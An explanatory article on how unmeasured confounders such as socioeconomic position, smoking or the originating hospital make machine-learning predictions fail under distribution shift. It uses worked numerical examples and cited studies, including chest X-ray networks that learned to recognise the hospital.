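# How unmeasured confounders make machine learning unreliable on new data

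## How a missing variable changes what a feature predicts

Supervised machine learning fits a rule that uses measurements to guess something else. The measurements, called features and written $x$, might be a patient's age and weight or the pixels of an X-ray. The thing to guess, called the label and written $y$, might be whether the patient has heart disease. A learning algorithm receives many examples with both $x$ and $y$ and picks a function $f$ for which $f(x)$ is close to $y$. People then use $f$ to guess $y$ in cases where they have only $x$.

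Ordinary training follows a recipe called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Choose a loss $L$ that scores how wrong a guess is, such as the squared difference, and pick the $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(y_i,f(x_i))$$

The goal is a low loss on new cases, and ERM uses the average loss on the training examples as a stand-in. This assumes that the new cases come from the same population as the training examples (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021, *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*). With enough data and a flexible enough $f$, ERM on a yes-or-no label learns the training distribution's $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of the label given the features. How well the model predicts in another population therefore depends on how closely this probability matches the one there.

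### Splitting the prediction by what nobody recorded

Suppose a third variable $c$ matters to $y$ and is missing from the data, as when a model predicts heart disease from obesity and the records omit smoking, the example in Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*. Take all the cases with a given $x$ and sort them into groups by their value of $c$. The share of them with label $y$ is the average of the shares within the groups, weighted by the size of each group:

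$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y,c\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c\mid x)$$

If $c$ is continuous, the sum becomes an integral, as in Zuo and Wang's *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026). The factor $P(y\mid x,c)$ is the probability of the label for someone whose $x$ and $c$ are both known, and $P(c\mid x)$ is the distribution of $c$ among people with this $x$. A model that receives only $x$ learns the sum and cannot separate the two factors. If $P(c\mid x)$ is different where people use the model, $P(y\mid x)$ can be different there too, even if $P(y\mid x,c)$ stays the same.

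*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that people who own more bookshelves have less periodontitis, a disease of the gums. The link arises because people in a higher socioeconomic position own more books and also get more dental care, not because shelves protect gums. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose the risk of gum disease is 20% for people in a high position and 50% for people in a low one, regardless of how many shelves they own. In the town where the model is trained, half the people have a high position, and 80% of them own many shelves, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then 80% of the people with many shelves have a high position, so the risk for people with many shelves is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%. For people with few shelves, the weights swap and the risk is 44%. A model that receives only the shelf count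 will learn these two risks, which are correct for this town.

| Where the model goes | People in a high position | Owners of many shelves, among high / low position | Risk with many shelves | Risk with few shelves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town | 50% | 80% / 20% | 26% | 44% |
| A poorer town | 10% | 80% / 20% | 41% | 49% |
| A town where shelves come with every flat | 50% | 50% / 50% | 35% | 35% |
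| A town where the well-off read on screens | 50% | 20% / 80% | 44% | 26% |
| A town where free dental care cuts the low-position risk to 20% | 50% | 80% / 20% | 20% | 20% |

In every row but the last, $P(y\mid x,c)$ is the same as in the training town. The learned link nonetheless weakens, vanishes and reverses.

### Three things that can change

By Bayes' rule, the weights $P(c\mid x)$ are proportional to $P(x\mid c)\,P(c)$. Three quantities can therefore differ between two populations.

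The missing variable can become more or less common, as in the poorer town, which changes $P(c)$. There, the change only shrinks the gap, because having many shelves still predicts a high position and shelves have no effect of their own. If $x$ is also related to $y$ within each group, mixing groups can flip the sign of the overall relation. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated data from several environments (data sources with their own distributions) that differed in the average of a hidden variable. The outcome rose with $x$ within each environment, but a straight line fitted to the pooled data sloped downward. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

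The relationship between $c$ and the feature, $P(x\mid c)$, can also change, as it does in the flats with fitted shelves and the town of screen readers. The distribution of position and its effect on gums stay the same, but a shelf count no longer indicates position in the same way.

The mechanism that produces $y$ can also change, which changes $P(y\mid x,c)$ itself. Free dental care does this in the last row. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives a clinical example in which a hospital revises its treatment protocol, and patients with the same features as before now have different outcomes.

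Suppose someone had recorded socioeconomic position and given it to the model along with the shelf count. The model would learn $P(y\mid x,c)$, which doesn't depend on $P(c)$ or $P(x\mid c)$. It would predict 20% for people in a high position and 50% for everyone else, and those predictions would hold in each of the first four towns. In the fifth town, $P(y\mid x,c)$ itself has changed, so the model would still predict 50% for people whose risk is now 20%.

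Free dental care is another missing variable, and adding it to $c$ would in principle restore a stable $P(y\mid x,c)$. But nobody in the training town had free dental care, so a model cannot learn its effect from the training data. The same limit applies to changes in $P(c)$. Dockès and colleagues point out, for example, that reweighting cannot add women to a dataset that contains only men. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) notes that errors in recording $c$ also cause trouble, because a noisy $c$ leaves some of the hidden variation unmeasured.

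### Covariate shift and confounding shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which probabilities change. Under covariate shift, the inputs become more or less common while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Srivastava and colleagues observe that the best possible classifier for the training distribution remains the best possible one after such a shift. Dockès and colleagues stress that a model must be flexible enough to capture $P(y\mid x)$ to benefit from this. A straight line that approximates a curve well where the training cases lie may approximate it badly where the new cases lie. Under label shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x\mid y)$ does not, as when a disease is more common in one hospital but has the same symptoms. Under concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes.

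These names describe how the data change, and Reddy and colleagues trace the changes to a common source, a shift in the distribution of a hidden variable. If the hidden variable affects $y$ only through $x$, $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same and the result is covariate shift. If it affects $x$ only through $y$, $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same and the result is label shift. If it affects both directly, the observable distributions can all change at once, and the assumption behind a correction for covariate shift or label shift no longer holds.

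In that last situation, called confounding shift, the distribution of an unmeasured confounder (a variable that affects both feature and label) changes between environments. Reddy and colleagues add the condition that $P(x,y\mid c)$ stays fixed. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) calls much the same assumption "latent shift". Srivastava and colleagues need a weaker condition, that $P(y\mid x,c)$ stays fixed, which means the populations differ by a covariate shift in $x$ and $c$ together. The poorer town satisfies both conditions, but the town of screen readers satisfies only the weaker one, because the relationship between position and shelves has changed there as well. A method's guarantee may therefore cover one town and not the other.

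### Confounders and other missing variables

A missing variable can make a model unreliable even if it isn't a confounder. Causal graphs help distinguish the possible cases. *Causality matters in medical imaging* defines an arrow from $a$ to $b$ to mean that forcing $a$ to take different values changes the probability of $b$ while all else stays constant. Following the arrows from any variable never leads back to it.

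| Role | Graph | Example from Bashir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | x ← c → y | Socioeconomic position affects both shelf ownership and gum disease |
| Mediator | x → c → y | Socioeconomic position improves knowledge of oral hygiene, which lowers the risk of gum disease |
| Effect modifier | x → y ← c | Smoking may affect the gums differently in younger and older adults |
| Selection | x → s ← y | Plaque control and immune response both influence gum disease, and a study recruits only people who have it |

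The identity for $P(y\mid x)$ covers the first three rows, but $P(c\mid x)$ has a different meaning in each. An effect modifier can be independent of $x$, so that $P(c\mid x) = P(c)$. For example, if age modifies the effect of smoking on gum health, a model trained on a young population can fail in an old one even without confounding. With a mediator, $P(c\mid x)$ results from the effect of $x$ on $c$. The model can therefore still work if the new population has more people with a high $x$, but it becomes unreliable if $x$ no longer has the same effect on $c$.

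In the selection row, $s$ records whether a case got into the data, and conditioning on it creates an association between otherwise unrelated variables. A patient who has gum disease despite clean teeth probably has a faulty immune response. Good plaque control therefore predicts a faulty immune response among recruited patients but not in the general population, even though neither causes the other.

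A variable's role depends on the question and the assumed graph. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* shows medical treatment as a confounder, a mediator and a collider (a common effect) of the same two variables, disease severity and survival.

### When recording c is enough

To judge whether a proposed $c$ is the right one, Srivastava and colleagues introduce a variable $z$ that indicates whether each case comes from the training or the test distribution. The pair $(x,c)$ suffices when $y$ is independent of $z$ given $x$ and $c$, so once $x$ and $c$ are known, learning which population a person belongs to should add no information about the label.

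D-separation is a way to check this condition from the graph. It considers every path between $z$ and $y$, regardless of the direction of the arrows. Conditioning on $x$ and $c$ blocks any path where one of them is the middle of a chain (→ c →) or a fork (← c →). A collider (→ x ←) blocks a path unless we condition on it or on anything it causes. If every path is blocked given $x$ and $c$, the condition holds.

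In the town examples, a poorer town adds an arrow from $z$ to $c$, and conditioning on $c$ blocks the resulting path z → c → y. The fitted shelves add an arrow from $z$ to $x$. Although this arrow affects only the feature directly, $x$ is now a collider on the path z → x ← c → y, so any model that uses $x$ conditions on it and opens the path. Recording $c$ and conditioning on it closes the path again. Free dental care adds an arrow directly from $z$ to $y$, which no choice of $c$ can block.

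Dockès and colleagues give a similar medical example. A model estimates a tumour's volume from a scan whose brightness depends on both the tumour and the dose of contrast agent. Dropping scans because of how they look doesn't change the relation between scan and tumour, but the relation does change if patients with a low dose are less likely to enter the training set. A bright scan can come from a large tumour or a large dose, and large doses are then over-represented in training, so the model attributes too much of the brightness to the dose and underestimates tumours in the clinic. Recording the dose would fix this error.

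All this requires that somebody can draw the graph. Srivastava and colleagues state that their condition does not guarantee that a suitable $c$ exists or give a way to find one. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* goes further and calls generalisation under unknown confounders fundamentally infeasible. That seems right if the hidden variable can change in any way, but too strong if the size of the change is limited or a measured variable can serve as a proxy.

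### Useful until something moves

A confounded association can be enough for prediction. In an example from Bashir and colleagues, yellow fingertips may predict gum disease well, even though cleaning them would not treat it. Dockès and colleagues cite a standard causal inference textbook for the claim that a purely predictive analysis needs no adjustment for confounding. To test the effect of adjusting anyway, they trained models to predict who smokes, using 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested them on samples with a different age distribution. Replacing the features with what remained after regressing out age made the predictions worse in every configuration, with or without a shift, because age was part of the signal. Giving the model the confounder $c$ (here, age) as an extra input, instead of regressing it out of the features, keeps that signal.

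In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in a controlled setting. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training images | Test: watermark tied to dogs | Test: watermark on half of each | Test: no watermark |
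|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark tied to dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

While the watermark was still linked to the animal in the picture, models that could use it performed better, and anyone choosing by test scores from the same source would have picked them. Performance falls most when cats carry the watermark as often as dogs, presumably because the watermark then misleads the model on particular images, whereas removing it from every image shifts all the scores in the same direction. In a second experiment, the researchers darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures, and the score fell from 0.97 to 0.64. Because the researchers set these associations by hand, the study isolates the effect of losing one but doesn't show how often they occur naturally.

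People usually call such a cue a spurious correlation, but the phrase has several meanings. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 works and found that machine learning researchers tend to use other standards: whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to unseen data, whether a human would use it, and whether it does harm. A correlation can be spurious by one standard but not by another. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model could still use the brightness of the night to predict the tidal range fairly well on unseen data.

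From here on, a spurious correlation means an association between a feature and the label that may not hold when the population or setting changes. This definition is closest to the generalisation standard. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation survives every conceivable change, and that authors rarely specify which changes they mean, so anyone who calls a correlation spurious needs to name the change. Even a causal relation can be spurious in this sense, if an unmeasured effect modifier shifts with the population or setting.

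### Why more data does not help

If the training town's health service surveyed ten times as many people, the estimates of 26% and 44% would become more precise, but they would still describe only the training town. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for $P(c\mid x)$ being different elsewhere. Testing on a random tenth of the survey wouldn't reveal that difference either, because the held-out people have the same mix of positions as the rest. Dockès and colleagues add that even a dataset from an independent team can share the bias, for instance if severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere.

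The survey results also fit very different explanations. The same 26% and 44% would appear if bookshelves protected the gums and socioeconomic position played no part. The figures would then carry over to the town of screen readers, whereas in fact they reverse there. No number of pairs of $x$ and $y$ from the training town could show which explanation is correct.

Inspecting a model may not reveal whether it relies on a confounded feature. Clark and colleagues applied five popular methods for marking the pixels a model's decision depends on. All five gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, even for models trained on images without watermarks. Whether the watermark had been associated with dogs or spread evenly in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in its importance. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to link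 it to dogs, since the methods highlight watermarks simply for being conspicuous.

Data from the new population help more, but unlabelled data can mislead. According to *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025), a change in the distribution of $x$ can be identified from data, while a change in $y$ given $x$ is not inherently identifiable. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* warns against taking matching distributions of predictors or outcomes as proof that nothing has shifted. In the table of towns, half the people own many shelves and 35% have gum disease in both the training town and the town of screen readers. Someone comparing only those figures would see no difference between the two, but the town of screen readers is the only one where the model ranks everybody backwards.

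## Obesity, smoking and heart disease

Obese people get more heart disease than lean people, so a model trained on the general population can use obesity to predict it. Srivastava and colleagues imagine using this model at a drug rehabilitation facility where many patients are former smokers. Smokers are often underweight and have a high risk of heart disease, they argue, so a model without smoking among its inputs may do badly there. Medical data often lack risk factors like this because nobody observed them or because of legal or privacy restrictions.

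Srivastava and colleagues use the example as motivation and do not test it on data. We can work out when and how the association fails by using a few invented figures.

### Changing the share of smokers

Suppose that smoking adds 12 percentage points to a person's risk of heart disease, that obesity adds 4, and that smokers are much less likely to be obese than non-smokers. "Lean" here means not obese.

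| Invented figures | Share who are obese | Risk if lean | Risk if obese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 40% | 4% | 8% |
| Smokers | 10% | 16% | 20% |

The model's training data come from a population where 10% smoke. Out of 1,000 people, the 900 non-smokers include 360 obese and 540 lean people, and the 100 smokers include 10 obese and 90 lean people. The expected risks are:

- Obese: (360 × 8% + 10 × 20%) / 370 = 30.8 / 370 = 8.3%
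- Lean: (540 × 4% + 90 × 16%) / 630 = 36 / 630 = 5.7%

Given enough records, a model that receives only obesity learns these two numbers. Now suppose half of the 1,000 people smoke. The 500 non-smokers include 200 obese people and the 500 smokers include 50:

- Obese: (200 × 8% + 50 × 20%) / 250 = 26 / 250 = 10.4%
- Lean: (300 × 4% + 450 × 16%) / 750 = 84 / 750 = 11.2%

The association between obesity and heart disease has reversed, although obesity still adds 4 points to everyone's risk. If everybody smokes, neither the obese nor the lean group mixes smokers and nonsmokers. The obese then have a risk of 20% and the lean 16%, and the difference equals the 4 points that obesity adds.

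| Share who smoke | Risk if obese | Risk if lean | Model's prediction for the obese | Model's prediction for the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (training) | 8.3% | 5.7% | correct | correct |
| 50% | 10.4% | 11.2% | 2.1 points too low | 5.5 points too low |
| 100% | 20% | 16% | 11.7 points too low | 10.3 points too low |

Write $s_L$ for the share of smokers among the lean and $s_O$ for the share among the obese. The difference in risk between obese and lean people, in percentage points, is then

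$$4-12\,(s_L-s_O)$$

In the training data, 14.3% of lean people ($s_L$) and 2.7% of obese people ($s_O$) smoke, so smoking hides some of the effect of obesity, and the rate of heart disease is 2.6 points higher among the obese than among the lean. When half the population smokes, $s_L$ is 60% and $s_O$ is 20%, and the rate is 0.8 points lower among the obese. The association reverses only if $s_L$ exceeds $s_O$ by more than 33.3 percentage points, which with these figures happens when between about 36% and 83% of the population smoke. Outside that range, there are too few smokers or too few non-smokers for $s_L$ and $s_O$ to differ by that much, and the two are equal when nobody or everybody smokes.

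Srivastava and colleagues say that the link between obesity and heart disease may not hold for smokers, who are less often obese and more often ill. These differences can reverse the link in a mixed group of smokers and non-smokers, but not in a facility where everyone smokes.

### Wrong order and wrong level

When half the population smokes, the model ranks people in the wrong order, predicting a higher risk for obese people than for lean people. When everybody smokes, it ranks people correctly, but its predicted risks are far too low, which statisticians call miscalibration. The predicted risks are further from the true risks in this second population than in the first.

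Which failure does more harm depends on how people use the predictions. A clinic that can scan only some of its patients needs to rank them correctly by risk, while a doctor who offers a preventive drug to anyone with a risk above 10% needs the risk estimates themselves to be accurate. This model predicts a risk below 10% for everyone, so in the smokers-only facility the doctor would offer the drug to no one, although every patient has a risk of at least 16%. AUROC would not reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

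In the smokers-only facility, staff could compare the predictions with local outcomes and add 11 points to each, which would bring both predictions within a point of the truth. In the half-smoking population, adding the same amount to every prediction would not work, because the obese would still have the higher predicted risk.

Recording smoking would fix both failures. But only 10 of every 1,000 people in the training population are obese smokers, and on average 2 of them have heart disease, so the model would need a large sample to estimate their risk well.

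### If obesity affects smokers differently

The association can reverse among smokers alone only if smoking changes the effect of obesity itself, which makes smoking an effect modifier. Say the other invented figures stay the same, but lean smokers have a risk of 20% and obese smokers 16%. In the training population, the obese then have a risk of 8.2% and the lean 6.3%, so obesity still looks harmful. In the smokers-only facility, the model now ranks the two groups in the wrong order and underestimates the risk for both.

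This reversal does not depend on smokers being thinner. If 40% of smokers were obese, the same as among non-smokers, the training risks would be 8.8% for the obese and 5.6% for the lean, and the order would still reverse in the facility. Srivastava and colleagues call smoking a confounder, but in this case it would no longer be one. All three sets of figures give the obese a training risk of 8% to 9% and the lean about 6%, so one could hardly tell from the training data which set was correct.

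### What smokers weigh

The invented figures make obesity four times as common among non-smokers as among smokers. The real gap is much smaller. Dare, Mackay and Pell (2015), in *Relationship between Smoking and Obesity*, analysed 499,504 British adults from UK Biobank. They counted people as obese if their body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, was above 30. Their counts give these rates:

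| Group | Share who are obese |
|---|---|
| Never smoked | 24% |
| Current smokers, all | 22% |
| Current, fewer than 10 cigarettes a day | 17% |
| Current, 10 to 20 a day | 22% |
| Current, more than 20 a day | 29% |
| Former, smoked on most or all days | 30% |
| Former, smoked occasionally, fewer than 100 cigarettes in total | 20% |

If 24% of non-smokers and 22% of smokers are obese, and the invented risks stay the same, then in a population where half the people smoke, the risk is 13.7% among the obese and 10.1% among the lean. The reversal disappears, and no other mix of smokers and non-smokers would bring it back. Smoking would still make the model's risk estimates wrong.

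The claim that smokers are thin is safest for light and moderate smokers. After adjusting for age, sex, deprivation and other factors, Dare and colleagues found that people who smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day were slightly more likely to be obese than people who had never smoked. *Impact of smoking and smoking cessation on overweight and obesity*, a Scottish survey of 40,036 people, found that heavy smokers were overweight more often than lighter smokers, but less often than people who had never smoked.

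The premise that smokers are less likely to be obese also holds better among poor people. In the most deprived tenth of the UK Biobank sample, current smokers had 0.62 times the odds of obesity of people who had never smoked, whereas in the most affluent fifth, smokers were not clearly less likely to be obese. A facility whose patients come from poor areas might therefore fit the premise better than the national averages suggest.

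### What happens after quitting

Srivastava and colleagues call the patients "former smokers" in one place and "recent smokers" in another, a difference that matters because people often gain weight after quitting. *The Effect of Smoking Cessation on Body Weight and Other Metabolic Parameters*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of 62 trials in which people who quit gained an average of 4 to 5 kg within a year, most of it in the first three months, though between 16% and 21% of them lost weight. In an Australian study, *Weight Gain After Smoking Cessation and Risk of Major Chronic Diseases*, Sahle, Chen and colleagues (2021) followed quitters for an average of six years and found that they gained 3.14 kg more than people who kept smoking.

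Someone in the first weeks after quitting may therefore still have a smoker's weight, while someone who quit a year or more ago may be heavier than a person who never smoked. Unmeasured past smoking in the second group reverses the confounding, making obesity look more harmful than it is. Suppose half the population never smoked and half are former daily smokers, with the UK Biobank obesity rates of 24% and 30%, and the former smokers have the invented risks for smokers. The risk is then 14.7% for obese people and 9.8% for lean people, a difference of 4.9 points, although obesity actually adds only 4.

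Assuming that former smokers have the same risk as current smokers is a simplification. According to *No Paradoxical Effect of Smoking Status on Recurrent Cardiovascular Events in Patients*, most of the inflammation and blood clotting markers that smoking disturbs may take 5 years to improve after quitting and up to 20 years to return to the levels of non-smokers. Sahle and colleagues found that quitters had a lower risk of death than continuing smokers, even if they had gained more than 10 kg after quitting. A single yes-or-no variable for smoking would not capture the time since quitting, which affects both weight and risk.

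### Heart risk within each group

The other half of the premise, that smokers have a high risk of heart disease, is well supported. Canoy, Cairns and colleagues (2013), in *Body mass index and incident coronary heart disease in women*, followed 1.2 million British women for an average of nine years and estimated the risk of a first hospital admission or death from coronary heart disease between the ages of 55 and 74. The risk was 16.1% for smokers with a BMI below 25, and 14.9% for women with a BMI of 35 or more who had never smoked. Smoking therefore raised the risk about as much as severe obesity did. Smokers with a BMI of 35 or more had a risk of 26.9%.

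In three studies, higher BMI predicted more heart disease among both smokers and non-smokers, which counts against the version of the example where smoking reverses the effect. *Impact of cigarette smoking on the relationship between body mass index* (2009) pooled 38 cohorts from Asia, Australia and New Zealand, with 378,579 participants. For each extra 2 points of BMI, the rate of heart disease was 13% higher in current smokers and 9% higher in non-smokers. The other two studies did not find a steeper slope in smokers. In the American Nurses' Health Study, the heaviest women had 3.26 times the risk of the thinnest among current smokers and 4.36 times among other women. A study of 220,000 Chinese men found almost no difference in slope between smokers and non-smokers.

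These studies report risk ratios, whereas in the invented figures obesity adds the same 4 points to the risk of smokers and non-smokers. Adding 4 points doubles a non-smoker's risk but raises a smoker's by only a quarter. If the ratios are similar for both groups, as the cohorts suggest, obesity adds more points for smokers because they start from a higher risk. The model would then understate the risk of obese smokers by even more.

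The link between BMI and risk also depends on which outcome is used as the label. In the study by Canoy and colleagues, women with a BMI below 20 had an 11% lower risk of a first heart disease event than women with a BMI of 22.5 to 24.9, but a 27% higher risk of dying from heart disease. *Body Mass Index and Mortality in Non-Hispanic Black Adults* found that 5 extra points of BMI raised the risk of death from any cause by 25% in people who had never smoked, by 7% in former smokers and not at all in current smokers. BMI could thus be useless to a model that predicts death among smokers, even though it still predicts who will develop heart disease.

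### The obesity paradox

Among people who already have heart disease, the usual pattern reverses, and obese people often live longer than people of normal weight. This is called the obesity paradox. Fat may help these patients, for instance by providing energy during severe illness. The rival explanations are that thinner patients smoke more, that illness has made some of them thin, and that studying only people with heart disease distorts the comparison.

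Chang, Langa and colleagues (2017), in *The obesity paradox and incident cardiovascular disease*, looked for the effect of illness by analysing one American survey in two ways. They first took people who already had a heart condition or stroke when they joined, and used their weight at that time. Based on self-reported diagnoses, moderately obese people in this group died at a rate 18% to 36% lower than people of normal weight. They then took people who developed the same conditions during the survey, and used their weight before the diagnosis. The advantage of obese people shrank and was no longer statistically significant for any condition, but overweight people who were not obese still had lower mortality after a heart attack.

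Smoking also appears to matter. Andrew Stokes and Samuel Preston compared death rates in overweight and obese people with heart disease to those in heart patients of normal weight. AJMC's *What's behind the obesity paradox* reports an initial hazard ratio of 0.89, meaning the heavier group had the lower death rate. The ratio rose to 1.16 when the comparison group included only people who had always had a normal weight, and to 1.51 among people who had never smoked. The last estimate is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval, 1.07 to 2.15, is entirely above 1, which indicates harm.

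Most studies adjust for smoking, usually by sorting people into two or three categories. *How Dangerous Is Obesity* argues that this is too crude, because smoking varies in amount and duration and people misreport it. Smokers are thinner, so even a modest error in measuring smoking leaves a spurious negative correlation between obesity and death.

The invented figures also illustrate the dispute over selection. The odds of being a smoker are 6 times as high for lean people as for obese people in the training population, and 9.6 times as high among those with heart disease. Selecting only patients strengthens the link between leanness and smoking, much as it created one between plaque control and immune response in gum disease. If smoking also shortens patients' lives, obese patients will seem to have a survival advantage.

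In *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016) calculated how strong this selection effect would need to be to reverse the association between obesity and death. They assumed an unmeasured risk factor unrelated to obesity in the general population. When obesity multiplied the odds of death by 2.7, the association reversed only if the other links in the chain each multiplied the odds by about 20, and even then the reversal was small. *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer* describes work by Banack and Kaufman showing that selection increases the confounding caused by smoking.

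These results are compatible. If smoking and obesity had been unrelated in the invented population, selecting patients would have made the odds of smoking only 1.6 times as high for the lean, too small a difference to explain much. But smokers are thinner to begin with, and selection multiplies the existing ratio of 6 by the same 1.6. Sperrin and colleagues left that existing association out of their model. Illness-related weight loss is the explanation with the most direct support, since the paradox largely disappears when researchers use earlier weights. Smoking probably contributes to the paradox too, and selection increases its contribution.

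The question remains open. *Impact of diabetes mellitus and body mass index on long-term survival*, a registry study of patients with a blocked coronary artery, still found the lowest mortality at a BMI of about 32. The *ANMCO (Italian Association of Hospital Cardiologists) scientific statement* says the paradox is not yet clearly defined, but also that genetic studies strongly support obesity as a cause of cardiovascular disease. A survival advantage among patients would therefore not mean that obesity protects healthy people from becoming ill.

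The paradox is a more realistic danger for a predictive model than the reversal in the rehabilitation facility. A model trained to predict death among heart patients could learn to associate obesity with a lower risk of death, which would mislead anyone who used the model to judge the risk of healthy people.

### What else differs in the facility

The example assumes that smoking is the only relevant difference between the facility's patients and the general population. Patients in drug rehabilitation may also differ in drinking, drug use, poverty and age, all of which can affect the heart. If any of these changes the risk of heart disease for people with the same weight and smoking history, recording smoking will not be enough to make the predictions reliable.

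Heart disease may also affect who becomes a former smoker. Some people quit because they fall ill, so Sahle and colleagues excluded participants with existing disease to reduce this problem. In Srivastava and colleagues' causal graph, smoking blocks every path between heart disease and presence in the facility. But if people enter treatment because a heart attack frightened them into quitting, the graph needs a direct arrow from heart disease to presence in the facility, and recording smoking does not block that path.

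## X-ray models that learned the hospital and the scanner

In the rehabilitation example, nothing in the model's data reveals who smoked. An X-ray, however, can often reveal the missing variable, such as the hospital or machine that produced it. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed that a network can use this information to score well at the hospitals it trained on without getting better at finding pneumonia.

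### Three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Average age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Images with pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |

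Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate probably has two causes. First, most of its images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Second, its labels followed a looser standard than those at the other two sites. Software extracted them from the radiologists' written reports and counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

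The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They measured each network's AUROC on images held out from training.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on images from a single hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

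The network trained on both hospitals scores 0.931 on a test set that mixes their patients, the highest score in the table. Within each hospital, though, it does about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's patients. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score 0.861 on the mixed test set.

The sizes of the test sets and their pneumonia rates help explain the 0.931. In almost three quarters of the pairs that AUROC compares, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. In about a quarter of the pairs, both patients are from the same hospital, and there the network scored 0.733 or 0.805, depending on the hospital. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly.

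The network scored slightly higher at Indiana (0.815) than within either of its training hospitals, although the confidence interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885). The fall from 0.931 therefore doesn't mean that it read Indiana's X-rays worse than theirs. The 0.931 is misleading because a buyer could easily take it for skill at spotting pneumonia.

The predicted probabilities transferred much worse than the rankings. Zech and colleagues plotted observed pneumonia rates against predicted ones. The ideal slope is 1, but it was 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and 10.4 for the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai.

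### How the hospital affects both image and label

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, because these tokens differ between sites. But hiding the tokens would not have been enough. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. Differences in machines, image processing or file compression could leave such traces throughout an image.

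The confounding then works as follows:

1. The hospital affects how the image looks, through its machines, tokens and software.
2. The hospital also affects how often the label is positive, through the patients it X-rays and the way it records diagnoses.
3. Features that have nothing to do with the lungs, such as the token, are therefore associated with pneumonia in the pooled data.
4. ERM favours any feature that reduces the average error, so the network learns each hospital's pneumonia rate and combines it with what the lungs look like.
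5. At a new hospital, the same token or image texture may come with a completely different pneumonia rate.

Suppose a shadow on the lung multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 10 (an invented figure). A patient with this shadow has an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images are positive, and an 11% chance at NIH. A network that recognises the hospital would learn both numbers, each correct for its own hospital. But if a third hospital with a 1% pneumonia rate uses X-ray machines like Mount Sinai's, the network might predict 84% for a patient whose actual risk is 9%.

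The image $x$ almost determines the hospital $c$, so in the formula for $P(y\mid x)$ the weight $P(c\mid x)$ is close to 1 for one hospital and close to 0 for the others. The network effectively learns $P(y\mid x,c)$, although nobody gave it $c$. In the bookshelf example, knowing $c$ made the predictions stable because every town had people in the same two social positions. Knowing the hospital doesn't make predictions stable at a new hospital, because that hospital is a value of $c$ that never appeared in training.

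A model trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the inpatient images and 32.8% of the emergency ones. If the hospital moved a scanner from one department to the other, the association between scanner and pneumonia would change.

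### Varying the difference in prevalence

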